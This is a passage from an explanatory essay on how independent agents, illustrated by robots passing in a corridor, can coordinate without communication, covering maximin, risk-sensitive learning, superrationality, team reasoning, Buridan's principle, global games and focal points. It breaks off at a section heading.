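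Halpern and Pass report a Traveler's Dilemma contest in which the most cautious claim earned the least. In this game, two travellers separately claim between $2 and $100 for identical damaged luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, plus $2 for the traveller who made it and minus $2 for the other. Claiming $2 is the only equilibrium, and maximin recommends it because no other claim guarantees at least $2. Applying minimax regret twice gives $97. When 51 members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies, $97 did best, averaging $85.09 against all the entries, while $2 averaged $3.92. The result counts against maximin when a wrong guess costs a few dollars. It has little bearing on games with a large L, because no claim in the contest could lose anyone much.

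### When only one mismatch is disastrous

So far both mismatches have been equally bad. Suppose instead that the corridor has no doorway and runs north to south, with padding along the west wall and a chemical store along the east wall. The first robot travels north and the second travels south. If the first keeps left and the second keeps right, they bump softly on the west side. If the first keeps right and the second keeps left, they crash into the chemicals.

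| | Agent 2: A (left) | Agent 2: B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A (left)** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B (right)** | −1,000 | 10 |

The first robot's worst case is 0 if it chooses A and −1,000 if it chooses B, so maximin over single actions selects A. The second robot's worst case is −1,000 if it chooses A and 0 if it chooses B, so it chooses B. Both keep west, so they bump every time and get a payoff of 0. Only one robot needed to be cautious, since the other could then have passed safely on the east side. Maximizing expected value leads to the same two choices if each robot thinks its partner is equally likely to take either side.

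If each robot tosses its own fair coin, the average payoff is (10 + 0 − 1,000 + 10)/4 = −245. Disaster is far less likely under the mixed equilibrium, which is also the maximin mix. From the formula above, the first robot chooses A with probability 1,010/1,020, or about 0.99, and the second chooses B with the same probability. Disaster requires both robots to make their rare choice, which happens with probability (10/1,020)², or about 1 in 10,000. The average payoff is about 0.1.

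This mix has a guaranteed average a tenth of a point higher than the single actions, but its guaranteed minimum is 1,000 points lower. It also produces a clean pass only about 2% of the time, so it adds danger for almost no gain.

Trying to anticipate the partner's caution can be even worse. If the first robot predicts that its partner will cautiously keep west, its best reply is to pass on the east side. The second robot can make the same prediction about the first, and if both act on it, they meet at the chemical store.

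### Small risks taken many times

A chance of disaster that looks negligible in one meeting may be substantial over a robot's working life. If each meeting independently carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 meetings is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Keeping that figure below 1% requires a risk per meeting of no more than about 1 in 100,000. Anyone who sets a cap on the risk therefore has to state the period it covers.

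At L = 990, taking the 0.1% risk each time still has a higher expected value than waiting. Going ahead averages 9 points per meeting, or 9,000 over 1,000 meetings, compared with 2,000 for waiting. If the first crash ends all later meetings, a pair of robots that goes ahead averages about 5,700 over the same period. That is still more than 2,000, but the loss of future work removes nearly half of the gain over waiting.

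The 63% figure also depends on the risk being independent from one meeting to the next. Suppose that 1 partner in 1,000 always takes the other side. A robot that meets a new partner each time has a 63% chance of at least one crash in 1,000 meetings. But if it meets the same partner all 1,000 times, it has a 99.9% chance of never crashing and a 0.1% chance of crashing every time, unless somebody steps in after the first collision.

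### Does risk-averse learning settle the choice?

An agent's attitude to risk can also affect how it learns. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, model a population whose members meet at random. One member at a time reconsiders its action and usually picks the best reply to the current population, with occasional mistakes. It scores an uncertain payoff R by the *entropic risk measure*,

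(1/β) log E[e^(βR)],

where E denotes the average. As β approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary expected payoff. A negative β gives extra weight to bad outcomes and a positive β to good ones. The extra weight grows exponentially with the size of the loss. With L = 90, expected value tolerates a mismatch rate of 8%, but a robot with β = −0.1 would tolerate only about 6 in 100,000.

Mohammadi and colleagues study where a large population spends nearly all its time as mistakes become very rare. In one of their two-action games, each player gets 4 if both choose the first action and 3 if both choose the second. If they mismatch, the player who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 2. Sufficiently risk-averse populations settle on the second action and sufficiently risk-seeking ones on the first, so a designer could in principle steer the population by adjusting the risk parameter β.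 If one equilibrium has at least as high a payoff as the other and its action is at least as safe, and it is strictly better in one of these respects, a large population settles on it whatever β is. These are mathematical results, illustrated by small simulations, and they assume that everyone in a population has the same β.

The adjustment has no effect on a choice between A and B. If both matches have the same payoff and both mismatches have the same payoff, the best reply switches between A and B when half the population uses each, for every value of β. Mohammadi and colleagues call this case degenerate and exclude it from their selection theorems. By symmetry, the population is as likely to end up at A as at B.

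The limitation extends to every two-action, common-payoff game in their one-population setting. Risk attitude matters in their example because a mismatch gives one player 0 and the other 2. In a common-payoff game, a mismatch gives both players the same payoff, so neither action is safer. If one match gives a higher payoff than the other, the population settles on it whatever β is. If the matches tie, β does not help.

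Their theorems for larger games also don't show that waiting at the doorway is stable for cautious robots. The theorem for risk-averse populations requires an action whose worst payoff is strictly better than anything another action earns against it. S fails this condition because it guarantees 2, and a robot that chooses A against a waiting partner also gets 2. No symmetric common-payoff game can meet the condition, because the two players always get the same payoff when their actions differ. In their model, a population of waiting robots would drift away from S however risk-averse it was. A robot that tries A while everybody else waits still gets 2, and once a few robots use A and none use B, A is better than waiting.

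### Averages or limits?

The argument for expected value is that it accounts for both how bad a crash would be and how likely a match is. Over many meetings it also earns the most in total, provided that the probabilities are right and no single loss stops the robots from continuing.

Those conditions are hard to meet with unfamiliar partners, because a small error in the estimated chance of matching matters a lot when L is large. A defender of expected value can reply that the robot should allow for errors in its estimate and include lost future work and other lasting harm in L. But somebody then has to put a number on harms such as deaths, and the answer depends heavily on that number.

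A worst-case limit avoids much of this guesswork. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that maximin requires an agent to know only its own payoffs, and that it still works when there are several equilibria. Any combination of maximin strategies gives each player at least the payoff it can guarantee itself, whereas combining strategies from different equilibria can give less. This is a strong argument for using maximin when two robots have never met and could start a fire.

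Ismail objects that maximin ignores what the other player wants. The original justification for maximin assumes an opponent set on causing harm, but in a common-payoff game a crash hurts the partner as much as the agent. The objection is weaker here than in most games, because a well-meaning partner with no information about which side to take is as likely to choose the wrong side as the right one. It gets stronger as the agent gathers evidence about the partner, because maximin ignores that evidence too.

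A probability cap uses the evidence without requiring anyone to state a value for L, but it implies one. A robot that accepts a crash risk of up to 1 in 1,000 to gain 8 points, and no more, behaves like an expected-value maximiser with L set at 7,990. The cap's real advantage is that an owner can check it against crash records without agreeing on L. The doorway is safe only by assumption. If a passing forklift could hit a waiting robot, S would have a disastrous worst case too, and maximin's recommendation would depend on which remote accidents the designer had thought to include.

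## Can rational agents reason their way to the same choice?

The doorway is safe because it requires no agreement, but it pays only 2. To get 10, the robots must both choose A or both choose B. One might hope that two sufficiently intelligent robots could work out which, since each knows that the other is tackling the same problem. The symmetry argument is that they cannot, provided three conditions hold:

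- The robots share no labels. Nothing that both of them can observe, and would use in the same way, tells A from B.
- Each robot treats indistinguishable options alike. If swapping two options for both robots leaves the payoffs unchanged, it gives those options the same probability.
- The robots choose independently, so one robot's choice carries no information about the other's once their probabilities are fixed.

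Each robot then chooses A with some probability p, B with the same probability, and S with probability 1 − 2p. If both use the same p, they both go ahead with probability 4p² and match on half of those occasions. Their expected payoff is

4p² × (10 − L)/2 + (1 − 4p²) × 2 = 2 + 2p²(6 − L).

The best choice again switches at L = 6, from a fair coin toss between A and B (p = 1/2) to waiting (p = 0). Their highest possible average payoff is therefore the larger of (10 − L)/2 and 2. This is always less than 5, whereas they would get 10 if they agreed on a side.

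In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) prove a version of this for games in which the players either all win or all lose. They call a rule "structural" if renaming the options or the players does not change what it selects. No structural rule can guarantee a win if every winning combination turns into a losing one when some players switch to options that the rule cannot tell apart from their own. In the simplest case, two players must choose the same one of two options. The paper's everyday example is two cars that must each swerve left or right.

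Goranko and colleagues also suggest that when some options have indistinguishable twins and others do not, a rational player should avoid the twins where possible, because any reason for choosing one is an equally good reason for choosing the other. In the corridor, a robot following this rule would choose the doorway, the only option without a twin. But the rule is designed to guarantee a win, and it ignores the odds and how bad losing is. At L = 1, a robot that avoids the twins gets 2, while a pair that tosses coins averages 4.5.

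### Which condition could fail?

The robots seem to share labels, since both have options called A and B. Goranko and colleagues observe that every such game would become trivial if the players agreed beforehand to take the alphabetically first winning combination. Shared labels are not enough without that agreement, because "take the last" would be an equally good rule. Robots with no agreement need a convention or a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them.

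A rational robot also doesn't have to treat A and B alike. It can simply pick A without making a mistake in reasoning, because no argument shows that B is better. But it gains nothing by picking A unless its partner also tends to pick A.

Schelling objected to ignoring labels on more practical grounds, arguing that a theory of how to play should do at least as well as people do without it. The economist Robert Sugden develops the point in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. Players who follow a theory that uses only the payoffs match half the time, while people who notice that one option is more prominent can do better. The philosopher David Gauthier held that rational players cannot use information outside the payoffs. Sugden replies that Gauthier asserts this without defending it.

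Schelling and Sugden are right that a robot should use a clue if it has reason to think its partner will use it too. But their argument applies only when there is a clue, and two robots from different manufacturers may have nothing in common except the payoff table.

Even when the payoffs distinguish the options, players may have several sensible ways to use the difference. Goranko and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose X, Y or Z. X succeeds only if the partner also chooses X, while Y and Z each succeed if the partner chooses either Y or Z. One player might choose Y or Z because each works with two of the partner's options, while the other might choose X because it is the only option of its kind. Either rule guarantees success if both players follow it, but they fail if each follows a different one, so they also have to coordinate on which rule to use.

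### Superrationality and copies

When the agents reason alike, independence is the condition most open to challenge. The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter challenged it by introducing *superrationality* in essays collected in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Superrational agents assume that valid reasoning leads all of them to the same conclusion, just as two schoolchildren in different states get the same answer when they divide 507 by 13. Each agent therefore compares only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice.

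Hofstadter tested the idea by sending a prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. By his reasoning all twenty should have cooperated, but fourteen defected. Some of those who cooperated had other motives, such as not wanting to appear in print as a defector. The test was informal, but it shows that intelligent people do not automatically reason as Hofstadter hoped.

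Even perfect superrationality would not settle the choice between A and B. It works in the prisoner's dilemma because each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and only $19 if everyone defects. In the corridor, "everyone chooses A" and "everyone chooses B" both yield 10. The robots can be certain that valid reasoning would lead them all to the same conclusion, but that conclusion cannot favor either side.

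Hofstadter proposes that superrational agents randomize when they need to act differently. In his Platonia Dilemma, twenty people who cannot communicate are each offered a billion dollars for being the only one to send a telegram. If they all reason alike, the best plan is for each to send one with probability 1/20. The chance that exactly one person does so is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, so even the best shared plan fails more often than it succeeds. The best plan's chance of success falls towards 37% as the group grows.

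Unlike agents who are merely rational, exact copies share arbitrary habits as well as valid reasoning, so they easily make the same choice and find it hard to make different ones. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* uses this to raise a difficulty for any theory of how to reason about one's copies.

In ordinary game theory, swapping the names of one player's options changes nothing. For copies, the swap can turn a game in which they always succeed into one in which they succeed at most half the time, or never if their random number generators produce identical results. A theory of games between copies must therefore depend on names. The essay treats this as unavoidable, which seems correct because copies violate the independence condition and the words in their shared program act as shared labels.

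Replies to the essay propose ways for copies to differ. One suggests letting each player see its own number, so that player 1 could take option 1 and player 2 option 2. The reverse assignment would work just as well, but copies run the same program and will settle on the same assignment. Another suggests using signals from the environment, such as a traffic light, as shared randomness. If the players and everything they can observe are physically identical, however, they have no such difference to use.

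Another reply comes from *distributed computing*, the study of how separate processors work together. Researchers in this field distinguish *agreement*, in which all processors must settle on one value, from *symmetry breaking*, in which identical processors must come to behave differently. If two processors can exchange messages and have independent sources of chance, each can toss a coin n times and send the results to the other as a number. The one with the smaller number takes the first role. If the numbers are equal, each tosses once more to choose a role, and both accept the outcome. They end up in the same role with probability 1/2^(n+1). With n = 6 this is 1 in 128, or 0.0078, just under the 0.008 that a robot can tolerate at L = 990. The essay's answer is that messages are useless between perfect copies, because each could predict the other's message by asking what it would send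 itself. Independent coin tosses would make the messages unpredictable, but the robots in the corridor cannot exchange messages.

The table shows the highest average payoff that different pairs can reach in the corridor when the doorway is available. Both members of each pair of copies run the same program.

| Pair of robots | L = 1 | L = 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate robots using only the payoffs | 4.5 | 2 |
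| Copies choosing between "left" and "right" | 10 | 10 |
| Copies choosing between "east" and "west", with independent coins | 4.5 | 2 |
| Copies choosing between "east" and "west", with identical coin results | 2 | 2 |
| Copies choosing between "east" and "west", numbered 1 and 2 | 10 | 10 |

### The best common strategy is an equilibrium

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that if a designer gives every agent the best strategy they could all share, no single agent can do better by departing from it. The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several agents can carry out a policy alone, so the most optimistic agent tends to decide for everybody. The agents in the proof want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate.

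The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that n agents all use the best common strategy and that one of them could raise the payoff by changing its strategy alone. Let every agent make a small part of that change. Because the agents are interchangeable, each small change contributes an equal gain. The changes also affect one another, but these interactions shrink faster than the gains as the changes get smaller. A small enough change by everyone would therefore raise the payoff, so the original strategy was not the best common one.

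The argument uses only small shifts, so it also applies to a strategy that beats nearby common strategies but not distant ones. Emmons and colleagues prove the result for common-payoff games in general, including those in which only some agents are interchangeable. They also show that it holds approximately if the agents' payoffs differ slightly.

Being an equilibrium does not make the best common strategy good. Remove the doorway and describe the options as "east" and "west", so that the robots must differ. If both choose "east" with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and their expected payoff is

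2p(1 − p)(10 + L) − L.

This is highest at p = 1/2, so the best common strategy is a fair coin toss, which fails half the time and averages −490 when L = 990.

Armstrong adds that when the best common strategy involves chance, a single agent can change its probabilities without affecting the average payoff. One robot could choose "east" every time and the pair would still average −490. But its partner could then raise the payoff to 10 by always choosing "west". Armstrong notes that giving agents different roles may well do better than any common strategy, as it does here.

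Machine learning engineers often train one policy and give it to every agent. Emmons and colleagues point out that once training reaches the best common strategy, retraining a single agent cannot raise the payoff, so an engineer who tests changes to one agent at a time may wrongly conclude that no improvement is possible. Emmons and colleagues also searched for the best common strategy in randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. The strategy involved chance in 36% to 60% of these games, depending on their size, but never in generated games whose highest payoffs always went to players who chose the same action.

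Sometimes agents who share a strategy should not attempt the best joint action. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that get 1 if all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and 0 otherwise. Without assigned roles, the robots can achieve the second outcome at most 39% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the Platonia Dilemma, so they do far better if they all choose a.

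The theorem does not help separate designers choose between A and B when the options are "left" and "right". "Always A" and "always B" are both best common strategies, and each is an equilibrium. A single designer can install either one, but two designers who both know the theorem may install different ones.

### Choosing as a team

Superrational agents rely on thinking alike. Agents who use *team reasoning* ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes the economist Michael Bacharach, who defines team reasoning as working out the best feasible combination of actions for the whole team and then doing one's part in it.

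Sugden illustrates the difference with two footballers. One must pass left or right, and the other must run left or right to meet the ball, with no time to talk. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, 11% if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. Right seems the obvious choice, but if a player asks only "What should I do?", the answer is whichever side his team-mate chooses. A coach who tells both players to choose right is answering the question of what the pair should do. Sugden agrees with the philosopher David Hodgson, who first discussed this kind of game, that individual maximisation alone does not justify the coach's advice.

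Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, reached a similar position from moral philosophy. Utilitarians hold that people should bring about the best consequences, but they disagree about whether this applies to each person's act or to what people do together. Two waiting robots show the difference. Neither can do better alone, but together they could have had 10 instead of 2. Regan proposes that each agent first identify the others who are willing and able to co-operate, and then do its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave.

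The search for co-operators matters when a mismatch is severe. Suppose matching on B yields 11 instead of 10 and L = 990. Two team reasoners would both choose B. But if a robot's partner might instead toss a coin between A and B, choosing B is better than waiting only if the robot is at least 98.2% sure that its partner is a team reasoner. Bacharach's definition doesn't include this check, although Sugden's account of a team includes beliefs about whether the other members reason in the same way.

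An agent that finds no one to co-operate with should adapt to what the others do. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a blog post on Regan's theory, gives an example with two people, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button. The best result requires both to push, but if only one pushes, the result is worse than if neither does. If Poof has decided not to push, Whiff should not push either.

Telling agents that any equilibrium is acceptable isn't enough, as a puzzle in Schwarz's *The three pilots problem for CDT* shows. Three pilots with the same goal vote separately on whether to continue a voyage or divert for medical help, and two votes are enough to divert. Diverting is best only if cosmic rays have hit a pilot. This is unlikely, but a pilot who has been hit votes at random. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree. If healthy pilots always vote alike, disagreement means that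 one has been hit, so each healthy pilot should vote to divert. The ship then diverts needlessly on almost every voyage.

Schwarz finds three equilibria. In the first, every healthy pilot votes to divert. In the second, each votes to continue with probability 0.9995, and in the third, with probability 0.0005. If it is rational to follow any of the three, a pilot does not know which one the others will follow, and Schwarz argues that this uncertainty leads back to diverting. He therefore favours a rule that rational agents must choose the best equilibrium. Under this rule, all three pilots vote to continue with probability 0.9995, and the ship almost certainly reaches its destination.

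### Can a team break an exact tie?

All these proposals can select the better of two unequal equilibria, but none can select between A and B from the payoffs alone. Sugden describes team reasoning as applying to the joint strategy that "uniquely maximizes" the team's objective, if there is one. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) finds that in a game with two equally good outcomes, team reasoning could justify either. Schwarz's rule likewise needs a single best equilibrium. In the corridor, a team can conclude that its members should both choose A or both choose B, but this does not tell either robot which to choose.

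Gauthier tried to remove the tie by redescribing the options. In his example, two people must meet in London but have not settled which of two stations to use, and meeting at either is worth 5. Suppose one station's railway is more prominent because it carries more passengers. The travellers can describe their choice as "seek the prominent station" or "ignore prominence and pick at random". If both seek it, they get 5. Otherwise they meet half the time and average 2.5. Both seeking the prominent station is therefore the unique best equilibrium of the redescribed game, so a team reasoner can choose it.

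In the corridor without a doorway, the same redescription gives 10 if both robots seek the prominent side and (10 − L)/2 otherwise. At L = 990, seeking the prominent side is 500 points better. But this requires both robots to already find the same side prominent. If one notices the handrail on the left and the other notices the better lighting on the right, they will crash even if both follow Gauthier's advice perfectly.

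Regan's procedure can break the tie when one robot is inflexible. If one robot always keeps left and the other knows this, the other's best plan is to keep left too, and both get 10. When both robots are willing co-operators, neither's behaviour is fixed in advance, so there are two best plans, and the procedure as Regan summarises it gives the robots no way to choose between them.

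## What happens when the options are almost equal in value?

Exact ties seem unlikely in practice. One side of a real corridor is usually a little shorter or smoother than the other, so passing on that side is worth slightly more. If keeping left is worth 10 and keeping right is worth 10.01, two robots that each take the better option will both keep right, without needing a convention.

The rule can fail if each robot measures the corridor for itself. When the difference between the sides is smaller than the robots' measurement errors, one robot may find that left is better and the other that right is better, and they crash even though both followed the rule.

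### Why separate measurements cause trouble

*Buridan's ass in coordination games* studies this problem in a simple game. The essay is named after the donkey that starves halfway between two equally good bales of hay.

| | Agent 2: X | Agent 2: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: X** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: Y** | 0 | u |

The value u lies between 0 and 2, and neither agent sees it directly. Each agent gets its own reading, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from u − ε to u + ε, where ε is small. The agents can agree on any plan before the readings arrive, which makes their task easier than that of two strangers in the corridor, but they cannot communicate afterwards.

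If the agents knew u exactly, they could both choose X when u is below 1 and Y otherwise, and always get the larger of 1 and u. Suppose they apply the same cutoff to their readings. When u = 1, each reading is as likely to be above 1 as below it, so the agents choose different actions half the time and get 0.5 on average.

No other plan avoids a loss of this size if the agents choose independently given their readings. For every such plan, the essay proves, there is some u at which the average payoff falls short of the best possible by at least 0.5. The proof looks at t(u), the probability that agent 1 chooses Y when the true value is u. A small change in u shifts the range of possible readings only slightly, so t(u) also changes only slightly. It cannot jump, even if the agent switches abruptly from X to Y at some reading. That leaves three cases:

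- If t(0) is at least 1/2, consider u = 0. The agents earn something only by matching on X, so they average at most 0.5 when they could have had 1.
- If t(2) is at most 1/2, consider u = 2. The agents get at most 2 when agent 1 chooses Y and at most 1 when it chooses X, so they average at most 1.5 when they could have had 2.
- Otherwise t(u) starts below 1/2 and ends above it, so it equals 1/2 at some u in between. There the agents match half the time whatever agent 2 does. They average at most half of the best payoff, which is at least 1, so they lose at least 0.5.

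The simple cutoff rule comes very close to this limit, with a largest shortfall of about 0.50003 when ε = 0.01. Better sensors shrink the range of u in which the agents are likely to mismatch, but they don't reduce the loss at the centre of that range.

The proof requires only that t(u) has no jumps, so agents who know u exactly face the same problem if their probability of choosing Y rises smoothly with u.

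### A random number that both agents see

The essay's remedy is shared randomness. After the readings arrive, both agents see the same random number R, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each agent converts its reading v into

f(v) = (v − 1 + √ε)/(2√ε)

and chooses Y if R is below f(v), or X otherwise. With ε = 0.01, f rises from 0 at a reading of 0.9 to 1 at a reading of 1.1. An agent therefore always chooses X below that range and Y above it. Within the range, a higher reading makes Y more likely.

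Suppose u = 1 and the readings are 0.995 and 1.005. Under the cutoff rule, the agents always mismatch. Under the new rule, their values of f are 0.475 and 0.525. Both choose Y if R is below 0.475 and both choose X if R is 0.525 or more, so they mismatch only 5% of the time.

The same reasoning works for every u. Two readings differ by at most 2ε, so the two values of f differ by at most 2ε/(2√ε) = √ε. The chance that R falls between them is therefore at most √ε, which shrinks towards 0 as the sensors improve.

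The agents sometimes match on the worse option, but only when the two are close in value. Counting both this loss and the loss from failing to match, the average payoff is within 2√ε + ε of the best possible at every u. The essay's proof assumes that every match is worth at least 1, but a match on Y is worth slightly less when u is just below 1. The bound still holds because such a match falls short of 1 by at most √ε + ε.

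The method extends to any finite number of agents and actions. The agents number all the joint actions in advance, give each a probability that rises with its apparent value, and use R to select one. Each agent then plays its part in the joint action it selected.

A commenter on the essay objected that R helps only against an adversary who cannot see it. Once R is known, the plan is just another cutoff rule. If R = 0.5, for example, the cutoff is a reading of 1, and an adversary who could set u after seeing R would set it to 1. R also doesn't help someone who counts the worst case over R as well as over u, which is how the guaranteed minimum treats a coin toss. And if the agents know how likely each value of u is and want the best average, they can instead fix a cutoff in advance where u rarely falls.

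The author replied that the guarantee applies to any u that does not depend on R, and that no number fixed in advance can provide it. The author agreed that agents who know the probabilities of u do not need R, but said the environment may be too hard to model for them to know where ties will be rare. The author compared this to Quicksort, a sorting method that can use random choices to work well on any list. The reply is convincing for an owner who cares about the average over many random numbers, but not for one who cannot accept a single unlucky draw.

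Shared randomness resembles *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) explains that a correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game with an added device that sends the players signals before they choose. In one of Aumann's examples, private but related signals give two players an average payoff of 5 each, while the best Nash equilibrium without signals gives them about 4.67.

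When all agents share the same payoffs and know them, signals cannot raise the best payoff they can achieve, because an average of payoffs cannot exceed the highest one. In the corridor, a public coin that sends both robots left on heads and right on tails earns them 10, the same as always keeping left, and they must also have agreed what heads means. In the game with readings, R is useful because the agents do not know u and want a good average at every value it might take.

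### When a mismatch is a disaster

If a mismatch gives a payoff of −L instead of 0, two agents that always choose X still get 1, because they never mismatch. This is at most 1 below the best possible payoff, and the gap reaches 1 only when u = 2. Under the cutoff rule, the average shortfall at u = 1 is (1 + L)/2, or 495.5 when L = 990.

The earlier proof extends to this game. If agent 1's probability of choosing Y passes through one half, the agents fall short by at least (1 + L)/2 at some u. When L is 1 or more, any other independent plan falls short by at least 1 at one of the extreme values of u. So no independent plan has a smaller worst-case shortfall than "always X". "Always Y" has the same worst-case shortfall, so the agents have to agree on one of the two beforehand.

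The table shows the largest average shortfall over all values of u when ε = 0.01.

| Plan | L = 0 | L = 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Always X | 1 | 1 |
| Separate readings with a cutoff at 1 | 0.5 | 495.5 |
| Separate readings with shared R | 0.05 | 33 |
| Shared coin, readings ignored | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shared R reduces the mismatch rate at u = 1 from 50% to about 3%, which is still far too high when L = 990. The agents do better if they ignore their readings and choose between X and Y with a shared coin flip. They then never mismatch, and on average they lose half the difference in value between the options.

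Hoping that near ties are rare is more reasonable if you care about the average over u. Suppose u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2. With ε = 0.01, the cutoff rule mismatches only about once in 300 meetings, and its better choices add 0.25 per meeting compared with "always X". But the cutoff rule has the higher average only if L is below about 74. At L = 990, the readings would need to be accurate to within about 0.0008 for it to do better than "always X".

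A shared reading would also solve the problem. If both agents apply the cutoff to the same number, they never mismatch, and an error of up to ε lowers their payoff by at most ε. The robots are therefore safer sharing one mediocre sensor than each using its own excellent one.

### Deciding in time

So far each agent has made a choice, but a near tie can also keep an agent from choosing in time. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that no physical device can be guaranteed to choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying input.

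Lamport, a computer scientist, gives the example of a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing. The driver crosses ahead of the train if they arrive long before it, and waits if they arrive after it. The car's position when the train comes depends continuously on the driver's arrival time, so some arrival times in between must leave the car on the track.

The argument assumes nothing about how the driver decides, so it still applies if the driver follows a rule such as "stop if unsure", because the driver must then decide whether they are unsure. Random disturbances do not help either. They make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but they are as likely to keep a randomly placed ball from falling as to make it fall.

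Two people walking towards each other can avoid a collision by slowing down continuously and stopping, although they may then take arbitrarily long to pass. Two aircraft on a collision course cannot stop. Lamport proves that if the aircraft must keep going and their paths depend continuously on where they start, some starting positions must lead to a collision, even if the pilots can climb or dive as well as turn.

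A rule fixed in advance, such as always passing a tree on the right, would remove the need to decide, but Lamport objects that nobody can follow such a rule without exceptions, because the tree may stand at the right-hand edge of the road. "Always X" has the same problem. If u could be 1,000, the agents would want an exception for very high readings. That exception needs its own cutoff, and two agents with separate readings could choose different actions near it.

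In a well-designed computer circuit, the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short wait can make it negligible. Lamport did not know whether such indecision causes accidents at railway crossings, and thought that investigators unaware of it would be unlikely to find out.

### Global games

Economists also use small private errors to predict which of several equilibria people will reach. In a *global game*, chance sets the payoffs and each player observes them with some error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) shows that in games with two players and two actions each, rational players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors vanish.

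In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) give an example in which two players each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, while not investing pays 0. Whatever the other player does, a player should invest if θ is above 1 and should not if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two pure equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

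Each player sees θ with a small error. A player whose reading is below 0 does not invest. A player whose reading is just above 0 thinks the other player's reading is about as likely to be below 0 as above it. The other player therefore invests with a probability of at most about one half, so the expected payoff from investing is about −1/2 at best, and this player does not invest either. This raises the threshold below which nobody invests, and the argument repeats from there. A similar argument, starting from 1, lowers the threshold above which everyone invests. The two thresholds meet at 1/2, however small the errors are.

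Players can choose different actions even when the equilibrium is unique. Morris and Shin note that the players' decisions are independent for any given θ. At θ = 1/2, each invests half the time, so they mismatch half the time.

The global-games result doesn't apply to the game with X and Y. The argument for it requires some readings at which X is best whatever the other player does, and others at which Y is. No value of u makes Y the better reply to a partner who chooses X, so "always X" remains an equilibrium. If the result did apply, the agents would have to use the cutoff at 1, because Y is risk dominant exactly when u is above 1, whatever L is. That cutoff is the worst plan in the table when L = 990.

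The two theories also make different assumptions about the agents. Players in a global game know how likely the possible payoffs are, and each maximises its own expected payoff without a joint plan. The agents in the essay may follow any plan they agree on, and the essay is about how badly that plan can do at a single value of u. Lamport's argument involves only a time limit and a continuous physical process, with no payoffs or second decision-maker.

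Experiments suggest that people's choices change smoothly near a threshold, even when they see the same exact number. Frydman and Nunnari (2021), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, had 300 people play 300 rounds of an investment game. Not investing paid a number shown to both players, while investing paid 63 if the other player also invested and 47 if not. The share of people who invested fell gradually as the number rose, and pairs were more likely to make the same choice when the number was further from 55, the midpoint of 47 and 63.

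In a second experiment, 100 people played against a computer that they knew would invest only when the number was below 55. They still made errors, and Frydman and Nunnari estimate that about half the randomness in the first experiment came from imprecise processing of the number. People shown the same number may therefore still act differently, whereas two copies of a program can compare it with a cutoff in exactly the same way. However, not investing was safe, so the game was closer to a stag hunt than to a choice between A and B.

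The implications of global games for artificial agents are less clear. *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (2025) proves that equilibria with cutoffs exist for any number of agents in a model based on chemical signalling between bacteria, but leaves open how well the agents coordinate at a given level of noise. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of language-model agents, cautions that the theory does not show that such agents form beliefs about one another in the way it assumes.

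## Do conspicuous options let people and language models coordinate?

People who cannot talk to each other often make the same choice because one option stands out. Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, although meeting there is no better than meeting in a bar. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*.

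A focal point can break a tie between joint actions with equal payoffs. Suppose a bright line runs along the left wall of a corridor without a doorway. If each of two robots thinks its partner is slightly more likely to keep left, then keeping left is the better choice for both. A robot that expects its partner to reason the same way becomes even more confident that its partner will keep left. As with Gauthier's prominent station, this works only if both robots notice the same clue.

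Even with a familiar clue, people often fail to match. In another of Schelling's informal tests, two players won a prize if both named "heads" or both named "tails". In one role, 16 of the 22 people chose heads, and in the other, 15 of 22 did. Two people drawn at random, one from each role, would match 58% of the time.

### Measuring how often people match

The *coordination index* is the chance that two randomly drawn participants chose the same option. If n people answer and m_j of them choose option j, the index is

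Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

An experiment by Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, gives a simple example, because its options had the labels A and B. Each student put one of two slips of paper into an envelope. Both members of a pair earned £5 if they had chosen the same letter, and nothing otherwise. Of 48 students, 40 chose A and 8 chose B, so the index is

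(40 × 39 + 8 × 7)/(48 × 47) ≈ 0.72.

Two fair coins would match half the time. Alphabetical order alone was apparently enough to raise this to 72%.

Experimenters often multiply the index by the number of options. This *normalised index* is 1 when people match no more often than chance and equals the number of options when everyone chooses the same one. For the students it is 1.43, out of a maximum of 2.

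### Picking, guessing and coordinating

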